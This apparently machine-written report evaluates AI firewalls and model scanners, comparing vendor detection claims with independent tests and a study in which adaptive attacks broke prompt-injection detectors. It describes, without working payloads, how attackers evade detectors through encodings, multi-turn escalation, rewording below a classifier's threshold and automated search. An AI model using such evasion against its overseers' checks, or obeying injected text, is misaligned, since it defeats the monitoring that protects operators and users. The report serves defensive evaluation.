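# AI firewalls and vulnerability scanning for machine-learning models: what they block and what they miss

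## What the products do and how their errors are counted

AI firewalls and model scanners are security products for organisations that run machine-learning models, especially the large language models behind chatbots, coding assistants and automated office tools. An AI firewall, also sold as "guardrails", is software outside the model that inspects its inputs and outputs and blocks or alters some of them. A scanner examines a model before anyone relies on it. Integrity monitoring tools check that the model in use is still the one the organisation approved.

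Demand for these products arises for two reasons. A language model receives both instructions and data as text, so anyone who can supply text to it can try to give it instructions. A model is also a file, often one that a company has downloaded from people it does not know.

### One model, from download to daily use

An insurance company that wants an AI assistant to answer its customers' questions might download a model from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish one. Most of the file consists of weights, the numbers (often billions) that are adjusted during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some file formats can also hold program code that runs as soon as a computer loads the file. A model file scanner searches for such code before the file is loaded.

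Even if the file holds no such code, someone may have trained a backdoor into the weights. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present, and a person cannot spot it by reading through the numbers. Some scanners search the weights for traces of a backdoor. Behavioural scanners send the model many test prompts and score the answers for failures, without examining its internals. Dreadnode, a start-up that tests AI agents with simulated attacks, claims to have more than 100 tactics (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*).

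After a model passes, it may be weeks before it goes live, and in that time people and scripts copy it from one machine to another. Integrity monitoring checks that it hasn't changed since approval. The company computes a short fingerprint of the approved files, or signs them cryptographically, and the server rejects any files that don't match. Further checks can cover the weights in memory, or the model that an outside provider is actually serving. A match shows only that the model is the same as the approved one, so a model that already had a backdoor when it was approved will still match.

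The company now opens the assistant to customers. A prompt is the text that the model receives and responds to. The company's software starts each prompt with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, such as to discuss only insurance. It may also use retrieval, which means looking up relevant passages in the company's documents and adding them to the prompt. If the company lets the model take actions, such as sending an email or opening a claim, by calling tools, the model is an agent.

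SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the test plan of a laboratory that evaluates security products, describes a typical route for this traffic through the firewall. The company's server sends the customer's question and the retrieved passages to the firewall, which checks them for personal data and injected instructions and forwards what passes. The firewall then checks the model's response for leaked data, toxic content and malicious code before the customer sees it.

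Agents give a firewall more to intercept because they call tools. In *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) also place the firewall between the model and its tools, and treat whatever a tool returns as untrusted input. They work for NeuralTrust, a vendor, and the paper is partly a case for a product category. They distinguish several ways a firewall can respond when it finds a problem: refuse the request, cut the answer off midway, mask the offending words, steer the user to a safe reply, or only raise an alert. Masking a stray phone number keeps the rest of a useful answer, which refusal would discard.

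The most important component is the detector, which labels text as safe or unsafe. It is usually a small trained classifier or a second language model, and it must be fast because every request has to wait for it. The start-up Fiddler AI advertises a delay of under 80 milliseconds, according to Deutscher, and its rival Lakera advertises under 50, according to Check Point (2025), the security company that bought Lakera. Such short delays favour small detectors that judge one message at a time, but some attackers spread their intent over a conversation in which each message looks harmless. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues acknowledge that catching these attacks often takes another language model to analyse the history, and they call this the hardest part of the design.

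### The attacks

Most of the attacks these tools are supposed to stop fall into eight classes. Nearly all the examples can use the insurer's assistant.

| Attack class | Example | Tools that might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A user dresses up a request for bomb-making instructions as a role-play, and the model answers it | AI firewall; behavioural scanner, by revealing the weakness beforehand |
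| Direct prompt injection | A customer types text that makes the assistant drop its system prompt and promise a payout | AI firewall; behavioural scanner beforehand |
| Indirect prompt injection | A document attached to a claim contains text that makes the agent email the claims file to a stranger | AI firewall on retrieved content and tool calls |
| Data leakage | An answer to one customer includes another customer's bank details | AI firewall on outputs |
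| Malicious code in a model file | Loading a downloaded model starts a program that gives an outsider control of the server | Model file scanner |
| Backdoored weights | A coding model writes sound code until a certain phrase appears in the prompt, then adds a security hole | Scanner for backdoors |
| Copying a model through its interface | A competitor sends a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers | Monitoring of query patterns |
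| Tampering | An insider swaps the approved weights on the server for an altered copy | Integrity monitoring |

These categories overlap. A jailbreak gets a model to produce what its maker has forbidden, whereas a prompt injection replaces the user's or operator's instructions with an attacker's. One message can do both, and SecureIQLab treats detecting them as a single capability. Data leakage is more an outcome than a technique, since it can result from an injection or from an ordinary mistake with no attacker involved.

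Copying a model differs from other attacks on a running model because each query may be innocent on its own. Akamai's product page, *Firewall for AI*, lists model theft among the things the firewall can block. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues address it mainly by limiting how many requests a source may send. None of the 32 test scenarios in SecureIQLab's plan is an attempt to copy a model.

### Two meanings of "AI firewall", and a short history of the market

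Ordinary firewalls are not built to judge the meaning of a prompt. A network firewall examines addresses and packet headers, and a web application firewall compares requests with known attack patterns, such as fragments of database commands. Both can miss a malicious prompt because it arrives in a valid web request from a legitimate address, and the problem is in what the text means.

Marketing causes confusion because companies sell two kinds of product as an "AI firewall". One protects AI models, and the other is a conventional firewall that uses machine learning to recognise hostile network traffic, as security products have long done. Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024) calls the two "security for AI and AI for security". Check Point's announcement about Lakera covers both, since the company is buying protection for AI models and describes its own wider platform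 as "AI-powered". A buyer can tell the products apart by asking whether the firewall protects a language model or an office network.

The term "AI firewall" is older than ChatGPT. Shulman (2021), in *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million*, described the "AI Firewall" sold by Robust Intelligence, a start-up founded in 2019, as a layer that inspected and corrected data on its way into a company's model. Cisco completed its purchase of the start-up on 24 September 2024, and other large security firms soon made similar deals. Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025. SentinelOne signed an agreement to buy Prompt Security on 5 August, according to *SentinelOne announces acquisitions of Prompt Security and Observo with equity issuance* (2025), which describes its securities filing. F5 offered $180 million for CalypsoAI on 11 September (SiliconANGLE,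 *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M*, 2025). On 16 September Check Point announced the Lakera deal and CrowdStrike (2025) announced one for Pangea. Palo Alto Networks (2026) added Portkey, which makes a gateway for AI traffic, on 29 May 2026, and on 3 November CrowdStrike disclosed plans to buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode.

The companies that acquired AI security startups now sell bundles of tools. Cisco divides the Robust Intelligence platform into model file scanning, automated testing before use, and runtime protection. Palo Alto Networks lists similar tools and adds agent security, but neither company lists integrity monitoring.

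### Detection rate, false positives and the threshold

A detector typically gives each item a score, say between 0 and 1, and flags items that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. They should be read together, because a tool that flagged everything would have a detection rate of 100%.

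Vendors do not always give both a detection rate and a false-positive rate. CrowdStrike advertised Pangea's defence against prompt injection as having "up to 99% efficacy", which a footnote attributes to internal benchmark testing, but gave no false-positive rate alongside it. Check Point gave both rates for Lakera, with detection above 98% and false positives below 0.5%, but did not identify the test set.

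A false-positive rate depends heavily on the test set, and casual chat makes a detector look good because it hardly ever triggers one. SecureIQLab devotes eight of its 32 scenarios to harmless items that resemble attacks, including security training material that discusses prompt injection, order numbers that look like credentials, 16-digit numbers unrelated to payment cards, and long contracts that could be mistaken for an attempt to exhaust the system. False-positive rates on these items, unlike rates on casual chat, give some indication of how a detector would handle the everyday work of a legal or security department.

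### Why most alarms can be false

Whoever handles the alarms cares about a third quantity, precision, which is the share of flagged items that are attacks. Precision depends on the detector and on how common attacks are, which the vendor cannot know in advance.

Suppose the insurer's assistant grows to handle a million requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. That makes 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless requests. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 of the attacks and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the harmless requests, producing 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the day's 10,089 alarms are real, so the detector's precision is just under 0.9%.

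Nothing about the detector has to change for that figure to look completely different:

| Share of requests that are attacks | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The bottom row matters because it is natural to build a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless items. A detector can show 99% precision on such a set and still raise about a hundred false alarms for every attack it catches in actual use.

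Even with a more accurate product, most alarms would be false. At the limits of Check Point's claim for Lakera, a 98% detection rate and a 0.5% false-positive rate, the same million requests would yield 98 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones, or roughly one real alarm in 52. For half the alarms to be real at a 90% detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless request in 11,000.

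The effect of false alarms depends on whether the firewall only alerts or also blocks. If it only alerts, someone has to review each alarm. At one minute each, the 10,089 alarms in the first example would take 168 hours, the daily work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If it blocks, nobody has to review the alarms, but the company rejects 9,999 legitimate requests to stop 90 attacks. That may be acceptable for an agent that can move money, but it probably isn't for a chatbot that explains policy terms. The chatbot's operator will be tempted to raise the threshold until the complaints stop, which would lower the detection rate.

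### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

Researchers who attack these systems usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their aim with the defence in place. This differs from the share the detector misses. An attack may get past the detector and then fail because the model refuses it, and an attack that the detector flags may still succeed if the firewall is set only to alert.

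Studies also need to state whether an attack success rate is per attempt or per goal. Suppose testers make ten attempts at each of 100 harmful goals, succeeding exactly once on 60 of the goals and never on the other 40. The attack success rate is 6% per attempt and 60% per goal. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares one study's per-attempt rate with another's per-goal rate will draw a badly wrong conclusion.

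Composite scores can be similarly misleading, because products that fail in different ways can get the same score. SecureIQLab gives a product full marks for an attack that it both blocks and logs, 75% for blocking without a usable log, 25% for logging without blocking, and nothing if it does neither. Before any weighting, a firewall that blocks every attack but produces no usable logs would score 75%, as would one that blocks and logs three attacks in four and neither blocks nor logs the fourth.

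Success rates per attempt and per goal differ because attackers can try again. If each try has a 10% chance of getting through, and the tries are independent, the chance that ten tries all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so at least one succeeds about 65% of the time. The chance of at least one success rises to 88% with 20 tries and 99% with 44. If the tries are independent, a defence that stops nine attempts in ten is strong against someone who tries once but offers little protection against someone who keeps trying.

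If attacks pass 10% of the time on average, treating ten tries as independent gives a 65% chance that at least one passes. That estimate is generally wrong, and it can be too high or too low. Suppose one style of attack in ten always passes and the other nine never do. An attacker who picks a style at random and sends ten variations on it succeeds 10% of the time, since the last nine tries add nothing. An attacker who works through all ten styles always succeeds, even though the average per try is still 10%.

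Attackers can also learn from refusals. In an adaptive attack, a person or a program uses each refusal to infer what the defence blocks and revises the next attempt, so the chance of success may climb with each try. Messages within a conversation can also depend on each other, because an early message that obtains nothing forbidden can still make a later one more likely to succeed. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues cite two published techniques, Crescendo and Echo Chamber, that introduce the harmful content gradually over several turns.

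Defenders can use the same dependence. The firewall that Vendrell Farreny and colleagues propose keeps a record of each session, limits the rate of requests and sets a threshold for repeated jailbreak attempts. An account that makes ten clumsy attempts, for example, may lose access before the eleventh. This works only if the system can tell that the attempts come from the same person, and an attacker can prevent that by using many accounts or practising on a private copy of the detector. A static test, which runs each attack on a fixed list once, doesn't measure how attackers learn from earlier attempts or how the firewall uses its record of them.

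## Vendor claims and independent tests of AI firewalls

Two test laboratories published plans in 2026 for comparing AI firewalls, but neither seems to have released scores as of early December. Buyers therefore have only an academic study from 2025, a comparison by a company that sells a competing product, and benchmarks that vendors run on their own products.

### What a commercial firewall should catch

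SecureIQLab's test plan is a useful guide to what these products should do because it lists scenarios for each of three layers. Eight scenarios cover the user's input, three cover the documents the system retrieves, and thirteen cover the model's output. The other eight are harmless cases that resemble the harmful ones.

Suppose a customer asks an insurer's assistant why the insurer paid only part of a repair bill, and pastes in a card number for the refund. Some checks at the input layer only require counting. The firewall should limit how many requests each user can send and reject prompts long enough to tie up the model.

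Finding the card number takes pattern matching. A rule that flagged every run of 16 digits would also flag many order numbers, so the plan also expects a checksum using the Luhn algorithm. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. For a valid card number, the total is a multiple of 10. The test card number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30, and changing its last digit to 2 gives 31, which fails. But one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes, so if the insurer's claim numbers have 16 digits, the firewall also has to check the surrounding words, which the plan asks for.

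Prompt injections can't be identified by matching a checksum, so the detector has to assess what the text is meant to do. The test plan includes injections typed by the user, injections contained in outside content, and injections disguised with another language, an encoding or swapped characters. These disguises work if the detector can't interpret text that the model can.

The assistant next looks up the policy documents in a vector database, which stores passages as lists of numbers so that software can find those with similar meanings. The firewall at this retrieval layer should keep one client's documents out of another's results and catch instructions hidden in a passage or a file's metadata. Under the plan, it should also catch planted misinformation, which looks much harder. A forged policy document stating that the insurer covers flood damage contains no instruction for an injection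 detector to find. Controlling who may add documents would probably help more than having the firewall inspect them.

At the output layer, the firewall searches again for personal and financial data, now in the model's answer. It should also flag toxic content and invented citations, and stop attempts to extract the system prompt, including slow ones that reconstruct it over many questions.

Several output scenarios concern generated code, which is dangerous when other software runs it. If the assistant turns customers' questions into database queries, one bad query could delete records. If its answer appears on a web page, a script inside the answer could run in the customer's browser. Under the plan's stated goals for these two cases, the application should keep data separate from commands in its queries and encode the web content. Both fixes normally belong in the application's own code,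 so these scenarios partly test the software around the firewall.

SecureIQLab's test plan excludes training and fine-tuning pipelines, tools that report weaknesses without blocking anything, standalone agent firewalls, and firewalls for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. One scenario checks whether manipulated output can trigger an unsafe plugin, but the plan explicitly excludes full agent systems. Firewalls for agents are a growing part of the market. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*, describes one that the test would not cover. It examines agents' plugins, skills and MCP servers for malicious instructions and excessive permissions.

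### The 2026 test programmes

SecureIQLab considered 18 products for its AI security test, including Lakera, Google's Model Armor, Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS and the firewalls of F5, Akamai and Cloudflare. It planned to run each product with the vendor's recommended default settings and attack it with both automated scripts and human testers. The laboratory says it funds the test itself, though vendors can buy the right to use their results in marketing. *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the test's listing at the security-testing standards body AMTSO, gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date. No detection scores or false-positive rates from the test appear to be public.

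One SecureIQLab score is public. F5 advertises a "total security score of 97.09%" for its web security platform combined with its AI Guardrails. TechTarget's *SecureIQ report for F5 WAAP and AI Guardrails solution* (2026) adds that the guardrails raised "LLM security effectiveness from 19% to 97%". The 19% fits the view that conventional web firewalls miss most attacks on language models. The 97% is hard to interpret because the summary gives no false-positive rate and the evaluation covered no other vendor's product.

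The other laboratory, NSS Labs (2026), released its method for testing "AI Protection Systems" on 28 April. NSS Labs uses the term for products that sit outside a model, application or agent and enforce rules on it, which is close to what this report means by "AI firewall". The method has eight parts: prompt injection, data theft, resilience, accuracy of policy enforcement, agents and their tools, logging, speed, and working with different models. NSS Labs says it will run hundreds of thousands of attack variations and will not show vendors all the test cases in advance, so vendors will find it harder to prepare a product for the test.

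NSS Labs also tailors its tests to the features each vendor documents, and says it does not aim to name a single winner. This is fair to specialised products, but a buyer would have to check what each overall score covered before comparing two of them.

Keysight, which makes test equipment, is the lead partner in NSS Labs' test programme and helps develop and run it. NSS Labs' April announcement names no other supporter of the test. BriefGlance's *New AI Security Mandate* reports that AWS, F5 and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails, collaborated on NSS Labs' AI security white papers. Those papers advise buyers and are separate from the test. NSS Labs, like SecureIQLab, does not seem to have published any product scores.

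*中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026), a news article from 东方网 with a promotional tone, reports that a laboratory of the China Electronics Standardization Institute announced its first results under T/CCIA 006-2026, an industry association's standard for AI firewalls, in September 2026. The only product the article names is Huawei's HiSecEngine USG6855G, which passed. The baseline requirements cover security functions, the firewall's own security, central management and security assurance, and the laboratory also checked the product's AI-based protection. The article gives no scores.

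Despite the standard's name, the Huawei product seems to be the other kind of AI firewall, a network firewall that uses AI to recognise malicious traffic. The article credits it with detecting unknown attacks and AI-generated ones, but doesn't mention filtering prompts or a model's answers, so the pass isn't evidence that the product can protect a chatbot.

### What the Palit and Unit 42 studies measured

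*Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) is an academic study by Palit and Woods of the University of Edinburgh. They searched for products in August 2024 and found 13, nine proprietary and four open-source. They asked the proprietary vendors for trial or limited access, but most did not respond, and only four of the nine offered free trials. The results cover all four open-source tools and three proprietary ones: Lakera Guard, CalypsoAI's Moderator and Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield.

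Palit and Woods built a set of 500 prompts around four imaginary applications: a French translator, a personal finance assistant, a tool that writes database queries and a general chatbot. They wrote some of the attacks by hand and generated others with three automated tools. Only 121 prompts were harmless, and 30 of those used attack techniques without harmful intent. They ran each prompt once alone and once with the application's system prompt in front of it. They also ran a public collection by the company Deepset, which has 263 attacks and 399 harmless prompts. For comparison, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, whether each prompt was malicious.

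Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Product | Prompts alone | With system prompt | Deepset collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50% / 6% | 71% / 14% | 71% / 1% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36% / 7% | 48% / 7% | 39% / 0% |
| CalypsoAI Moderator | 30% / 8% | 32% / 10% | 44% / 7% |
| ProtectAI LLM Guard | 60% / 12% | 56% / 36% | 41% / 1% |
| Vigil | 52% / 9% | 42% / 4% | 45% / 1% |
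| Rebuff | 84% / 68% | Timed out | 76% / 29% |
| LangKit (similarity scanner) | 22% / 10% | 45% / 15% | 54% / 19% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% / 44% | 99% / 86% | 95% / 43% |

Every product that kept its false-positive rate below 15% missed at least 29% of the attacks. Rebuff and GPT-3.5 Turbo caught far more, but they did so by flagging a large share of all prompts, including harmless ones. Rebuff also took 29 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.07 seconds for Lakera. The false-positive rates are rough because the test included only 121 harmless prompts, so Lakera's 6% represents about seven mistakes.

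Adding the system prompt helped Lakera catch more attacks but tripled LLM Guard's false positives, possibly because a system prompt is itself a list of instructions to a model.

Accuracy, the share of all prompts that a tool labels correctly, is a poor guide to how well these tools detect attacks. About 76% of the 500 prompts were attacks, so a tool that flagged everything would have been 76% accurate, which is better than any of the seven products managed. On the Deepset collection, LLM Guard's accuracy rose from 67% to 76% even though its detection rate fell from 60% to 41%, because most of the Deepset prompts are harmless and it rarely flagged those. Palit and Woods write that all the tools detected more on Deepset, and suspect that its attacks are simpler or that vendors trained on it. That is plausible for Lakera but doesn't fit LLM Guard's lower detection rate.

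The second study comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells Prisma AIRS and promotes its products on the same page as the study. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared the filters built into three unnamed cloud platforms, in tests completed before 10 March 2025. The team put the same language model behind each platform and switched on every safety filter at its strictest setting. It then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks, all single messages. The jailbreaks came from a public collection and were known to have worked before.

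The strictest filter setting evidently differs between platforms. Platform 1's input filter blocked 53% of the jailbreaks and one harmless prompt, while Platform 2's blocked 91% and six harmless prompts. Platform 3's blocked 92%, two more jailbreaks than Platform 2's, but it also blocked 131 harmless prompts, 95 of which were mathematics questions.

The three output filters caught two, one and none of the 123. These counts are low partly because the model often refused by itself, which left the filters nothing to block. Unit 42 also found harmful answers that the filters missed.

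Unit 42 has a commercial reason to find fault with the cloud platforms' filters. Its results do not look especially slanted, though, since Platform 2 did well on both measures. The platforms' anonymity is a bigger problem for buyers, who can't tell which one to avoid.

### How a benchmark can flatter its maker

In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) identify two common faults in published tests of detectors. Vendors often don't disclose the operating point, meaning the threshold they used and the false-positive rate it produced. They also tune the threshold separately for each dataset. The paper is itself a vendor benchmark, since Goehausen and Sousa work for Constellation Network and are testing its detector, Gate.

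In Goehausen and Sousa's results across 16 public datasets, Gate caught 95.4% of attacks with a 1.0% false-positive rate at one threshold, and 98.9% with a 4.2% false-positive rate at another. A vendor could advertise the 98.9% without disclosing the threshold or the fourfold increase in false positives. The false-positive rate was the figure most often missing from the rival results that Goehausen and Sousa collected.

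Tuning a product's threshold for each dataset inflates its scores, because the vendor picks the threshold after seeing the correct labels, whereas a customer has to pick one before the traffic arrives. The usual summary score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. On BIPIA, a collection of indirect prompt injections, Gate's F1 was 80.2% at the threshold used for all the datasets and 91.9% at a threshold tuned for BIPIA.

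Gate's headline figures use a single threshold, which is to the paper's credit. To compare Gate with rivals, Goehausen and Sousa adjust its threshold to match each rival's false-positive rate. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold on the same prompts they then score slightly overstates the result. They report that Gate equals or beats Lakera on every dataset where the false-positive rates truly match, but that is only two of the seven datasets in the comparison. On one of those two, the false-positive rate is 29.5%, which few operators would tolerate.

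Gate has another advantage that matching doesn't remove. Goehausen and Sousa split the prompts into five parts and tested Gate on each part after training it on the other four. Gate was therefore trained on prompts from the same collections as the test prompts, while a rival may not have been. They also ran tests with a whole dataset left out of training, and Gate did far worse than its average on one that had an unusual role-playing format.

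The choice of attacks can matter more than the threshold. When Palit and Woods included the system prompts, Lakera missed none of the attacks from one automated tool, Garak, but missed 83% of those from another, PromptMap. A company that tested only with Garak could have truthfully advertised 100% detection.

Two vendors' benchmarks each rank the vendor's own product first. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) ranks Alice first of six, with an 82.6% detection rate and a 5.4% false-positive rate on more than 28,000 prompts. The attacks included prompts meant to produce hate speech and misinformation as well as ordinary injections, which probably favours a product built to catch both. GuardionAI's undated *Prompt Security Leaderboard* ranks the company's ModernGuard first on F1, at 86.3%. It lists eight products but gives no results for four, including Lakera.

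Alice and GuardionAI both tested Amazon's Bedrock guardrails. Alice measured a 46.3% detection rate and a 9.8% false-positive rate, while GuardionAI measured 5.7% and 0.3%. A lower threshold would raise both rates, so different settings may explain part of the gap. GuardionAI says it used medium to medium-high sensitivity. The two tests also used different attacks, but their detection rates for Microsoft's Azure filter were nearly the same, at 27.3% and 27.9%.

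GuardionAI's first place also depends on the mix of prompts. ModernGuard has the highest false-positive rate of the four products with results, at 16.3%, compared with 2.4% for Azure. This barely lowers F1 when attacks are common, and judging by the leaderboard's figures, nearly 60% of its prompts were attacks. If attacks were 1% of traffic and each product's error rates stayed the same, ModernGuard's F1 would fall to about 9% and Azure's to about 15%, putting Azure first. Alice would still be first in its own table under the same calculation.

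### Claims beside measurements

The table compares four vendors' claims with the closest available measurements. The Lakera figures come from Check Point's announcement that it was buying the company.

| Product | Claim | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Detection above 98%, false positives below 0.5% | 50–71% detection and 0.7–14% false positives (Palit and Woods) |
| F5's platform with AI Guardrails | "total security score of 97.09%" | 30–44% detection and 7–10% false positives for Moderator, from CalypsoAI, before F5's bid for that company (Palit and Woods) |
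| Alice | "significantly fewer false positives than open-source alternatives" | 5.4%, against 77.0%, 27.5% and 7.0% for three openly available models (Johnston) |
| GuardionAI ModernGuard | Higher F1 means "stronger, more reliable protection" | Highest F1, and the highest false-positive rate of four products (*Prompt Security Leaderboard*) |

The F5 comparison is inexact because the product has changed and the 97.09% figure also covers bots and ordinary web attacks. Alice's claim holds against two of the open models but is hard to justify against the third, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2.

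The gap between Lakera's claims and independent results is the most informative because several outside groups have tested its product. Lakera has also advertised a false-positive rate as low as 0.1–0.2%, which Goehausen and Sousa trace to an internal benchmark with settings tuned for each customer. The outside results they collected imply false-positive rates of 12.4% on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, and 17.4% on another harmless set, around a hundred times the advertised rate. The advertised and outside rates could each be accurate for the prompts tested, but a buyer can't check Lakera's figure without access to its benchmark.

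### The vendors' case

Vendors can fairly object to being judged on default settings when their products are tunable. A bank and a games company want different things blocked, and Lakera calibrates its detector for each customer during setup. SecureIQLab's plan rules out such tuning, and Palit and Woods did none. Their results also show how much context matters, since adding the system prompt raised Lakera's detection rate by 21 points.

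Tuning an AI firewall works better for reducing false alarms than missed attacks, because users complain about false alarms but a missed attack may leave no sign. To tune the firewall to miss fewer attacks, the buyer has to test it with its own attacks.

Vendors can also object that public tests age quickly. Palit and Woods list Lakera as updating its product daily, so results from a study that began in 2024 are weak evidence about the version on sale in late 2026. The attacks change too. SecureIQLab built its plan around the 2025 edition of a list of language-model risks from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security flaws. A new edition was out by August 2026. Writing for Akamai, Meiri (2026) says in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that the new edition gives more prominence to "excessive agency", the risk of a model having more power to act than it needs. Only one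 of the 32 scenarios in SecureIQLab's plan is devoted to that risk.

Old test attacks can also make a product look better than it is. Goehausen and Sousa point out that the well-known public attack collections are almost certainly in the training data of the models behind modern detectors, so a detector may recognise those attacks and still miss new ones. NSS Labs' plan to withhold test cases would help, provided it keeps replacing them. The public collections are also mostly static, and Goehausen and Sousa say they did not test Gate against attackers who revise their prompts to get past it.

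## Twelve published defences against attackers who adapt

The earlier product tests mostly ran each attack from a fixed list, so attackers couldn't learn from what the detector blocked. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who could. They released the paper in October 2025 and later published it at USENIX Security 2026. The figures here are from the 2025 version. Most of the authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and one of the defences they broke, Model Armor, is a Google product.

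Most of the 12 defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

Four of the 12 defences are detectors of the kind AI firewalls use: one from Protect AI, Meta's PromptGuard, Model Armor, and PIGuard, which comes from academic researchers. Of the other eight, three add protective wording to the prompt, three retrain the model, and two run a hidden check on it.

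### How a classifier-based detector works

PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are built the same way, while Model Armor's design is proprietary. The developers start with a small language model from the BERT family, which converts a passage into numbers that represent its meaning but doesn't write replies. A version of PromptGuard in the study has 86 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a large chatbot model. The developers then collect prompts, label each one harmless or malicious, and continue training the model on them, which is called fine-tuning.

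In a typical design, the model turns a text into a list of numbers, and a final layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total is z, the detector's score is 1/(1 + e^−z), which always lies between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12.

Training penalises wrong scores. For a malicious example the penalty is −ln(score), so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. For a harmless example the penalty is −ln(1 − score). The training program adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the total penalty over all the examples.

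The detector learns whatever features separate the malicious examples from the benign ones, without being given a definition of an attack. If many of the malicious examples contain orders to disregard earlier instructions, that kind of wording will raise the score, and an attacker who can get the same result with different wording may score below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, lowering a score from 0.88 to 0.49 is enough to avoid detection.

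### The search program and the contest

The automated attack on the four detectors repeats four steps. In the *propose* step, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) writes eight new versions of the injected text each round. In the *score* step, the program tries each version on the defended agent and records what the agent did, whether the detector flagged the text, and how confident the detector was. A second language model rates from 1 to 10 how close each attempt came to succeeding. In the *select* step, the program picks promising attempts while keeping some variety. In the *update* step, it updates the collection from which the next round draws its examples.

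The rating matters because a plain yes or no doesn't show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. If every early attempt fails, the program can only guess what to try next.

Nasr and colleagues ran this attack on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work, such as reading email or arranging travel, while one of the tool results contains injected text. The program could make up to 800 queries per scenario. A scenario counted as broken if any query got the agent to carry out the attacker's task, so the attack success rates below are per scenario, not per query.

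The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes and collectively broke all 40 challenges. Contestants typed injected text into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and learned whether the attack had worked. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Shorter attacks scored higher, which discouraged people from resubmitting an old attack with padding.

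### What got past the four detectors

This table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Detector | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
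| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The paper gives the attack success rate against the first three detectors as "above 90%", which is a slight overstatement given the rounded figures. PIGuard did better, at 71%, but it is also the clearest example of how static tests can mislead. It stopped the fixed attack in every scenario, so a buyer who ran only that test would have thought it perfect.

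PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of even the fixed attack, so the attacker's ability to adapt can't explain their failure.

The detectors slowed the attacker down. In the scenarios the search program broke, the median number of queries rose from 13 without a detector to between 21 and 46 with one. The increase would matter to someone who gets only a few tries, but it is a small obstacle for a program.

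The paper's evidence on false positives is in the last column, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, which falls when a detector blocks harmless material. Protect AI's detector and PIGuard each reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. PromptGuard lowered the share by only two percentage points, so Nasr and colleagues overstate the harm when they write that all the detectors substantially reduce usefulness, but it also stopped very few attacks. PIGuard's resistance may come partly from flagging so much, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would remain if PIGuard were tuned to a false-positive rate that operators could accept.

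Results also depend on the agent behind the detector. With GPT-5 Mini, a model that resists injections better, the search program broke 75% of scenarios with no detector, 75% with PromptGuard, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. A low attack success rate reported for a detector may therefore be partly due to the model.

As a group, the contestants did better than the program. They produced 123 successful injections under what the paper calls the strictest setting, and hundreds across all the detectors. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, covering several kinds of defence, the contestants together broke all 29 and the program broke 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios; the best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

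The contest's per-attempt rates are much harder to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A detector seems unlikely to help attackers that much, so the difference probably reflects who entered each challenge and what they had already learned.

### The defences that weren't detectors

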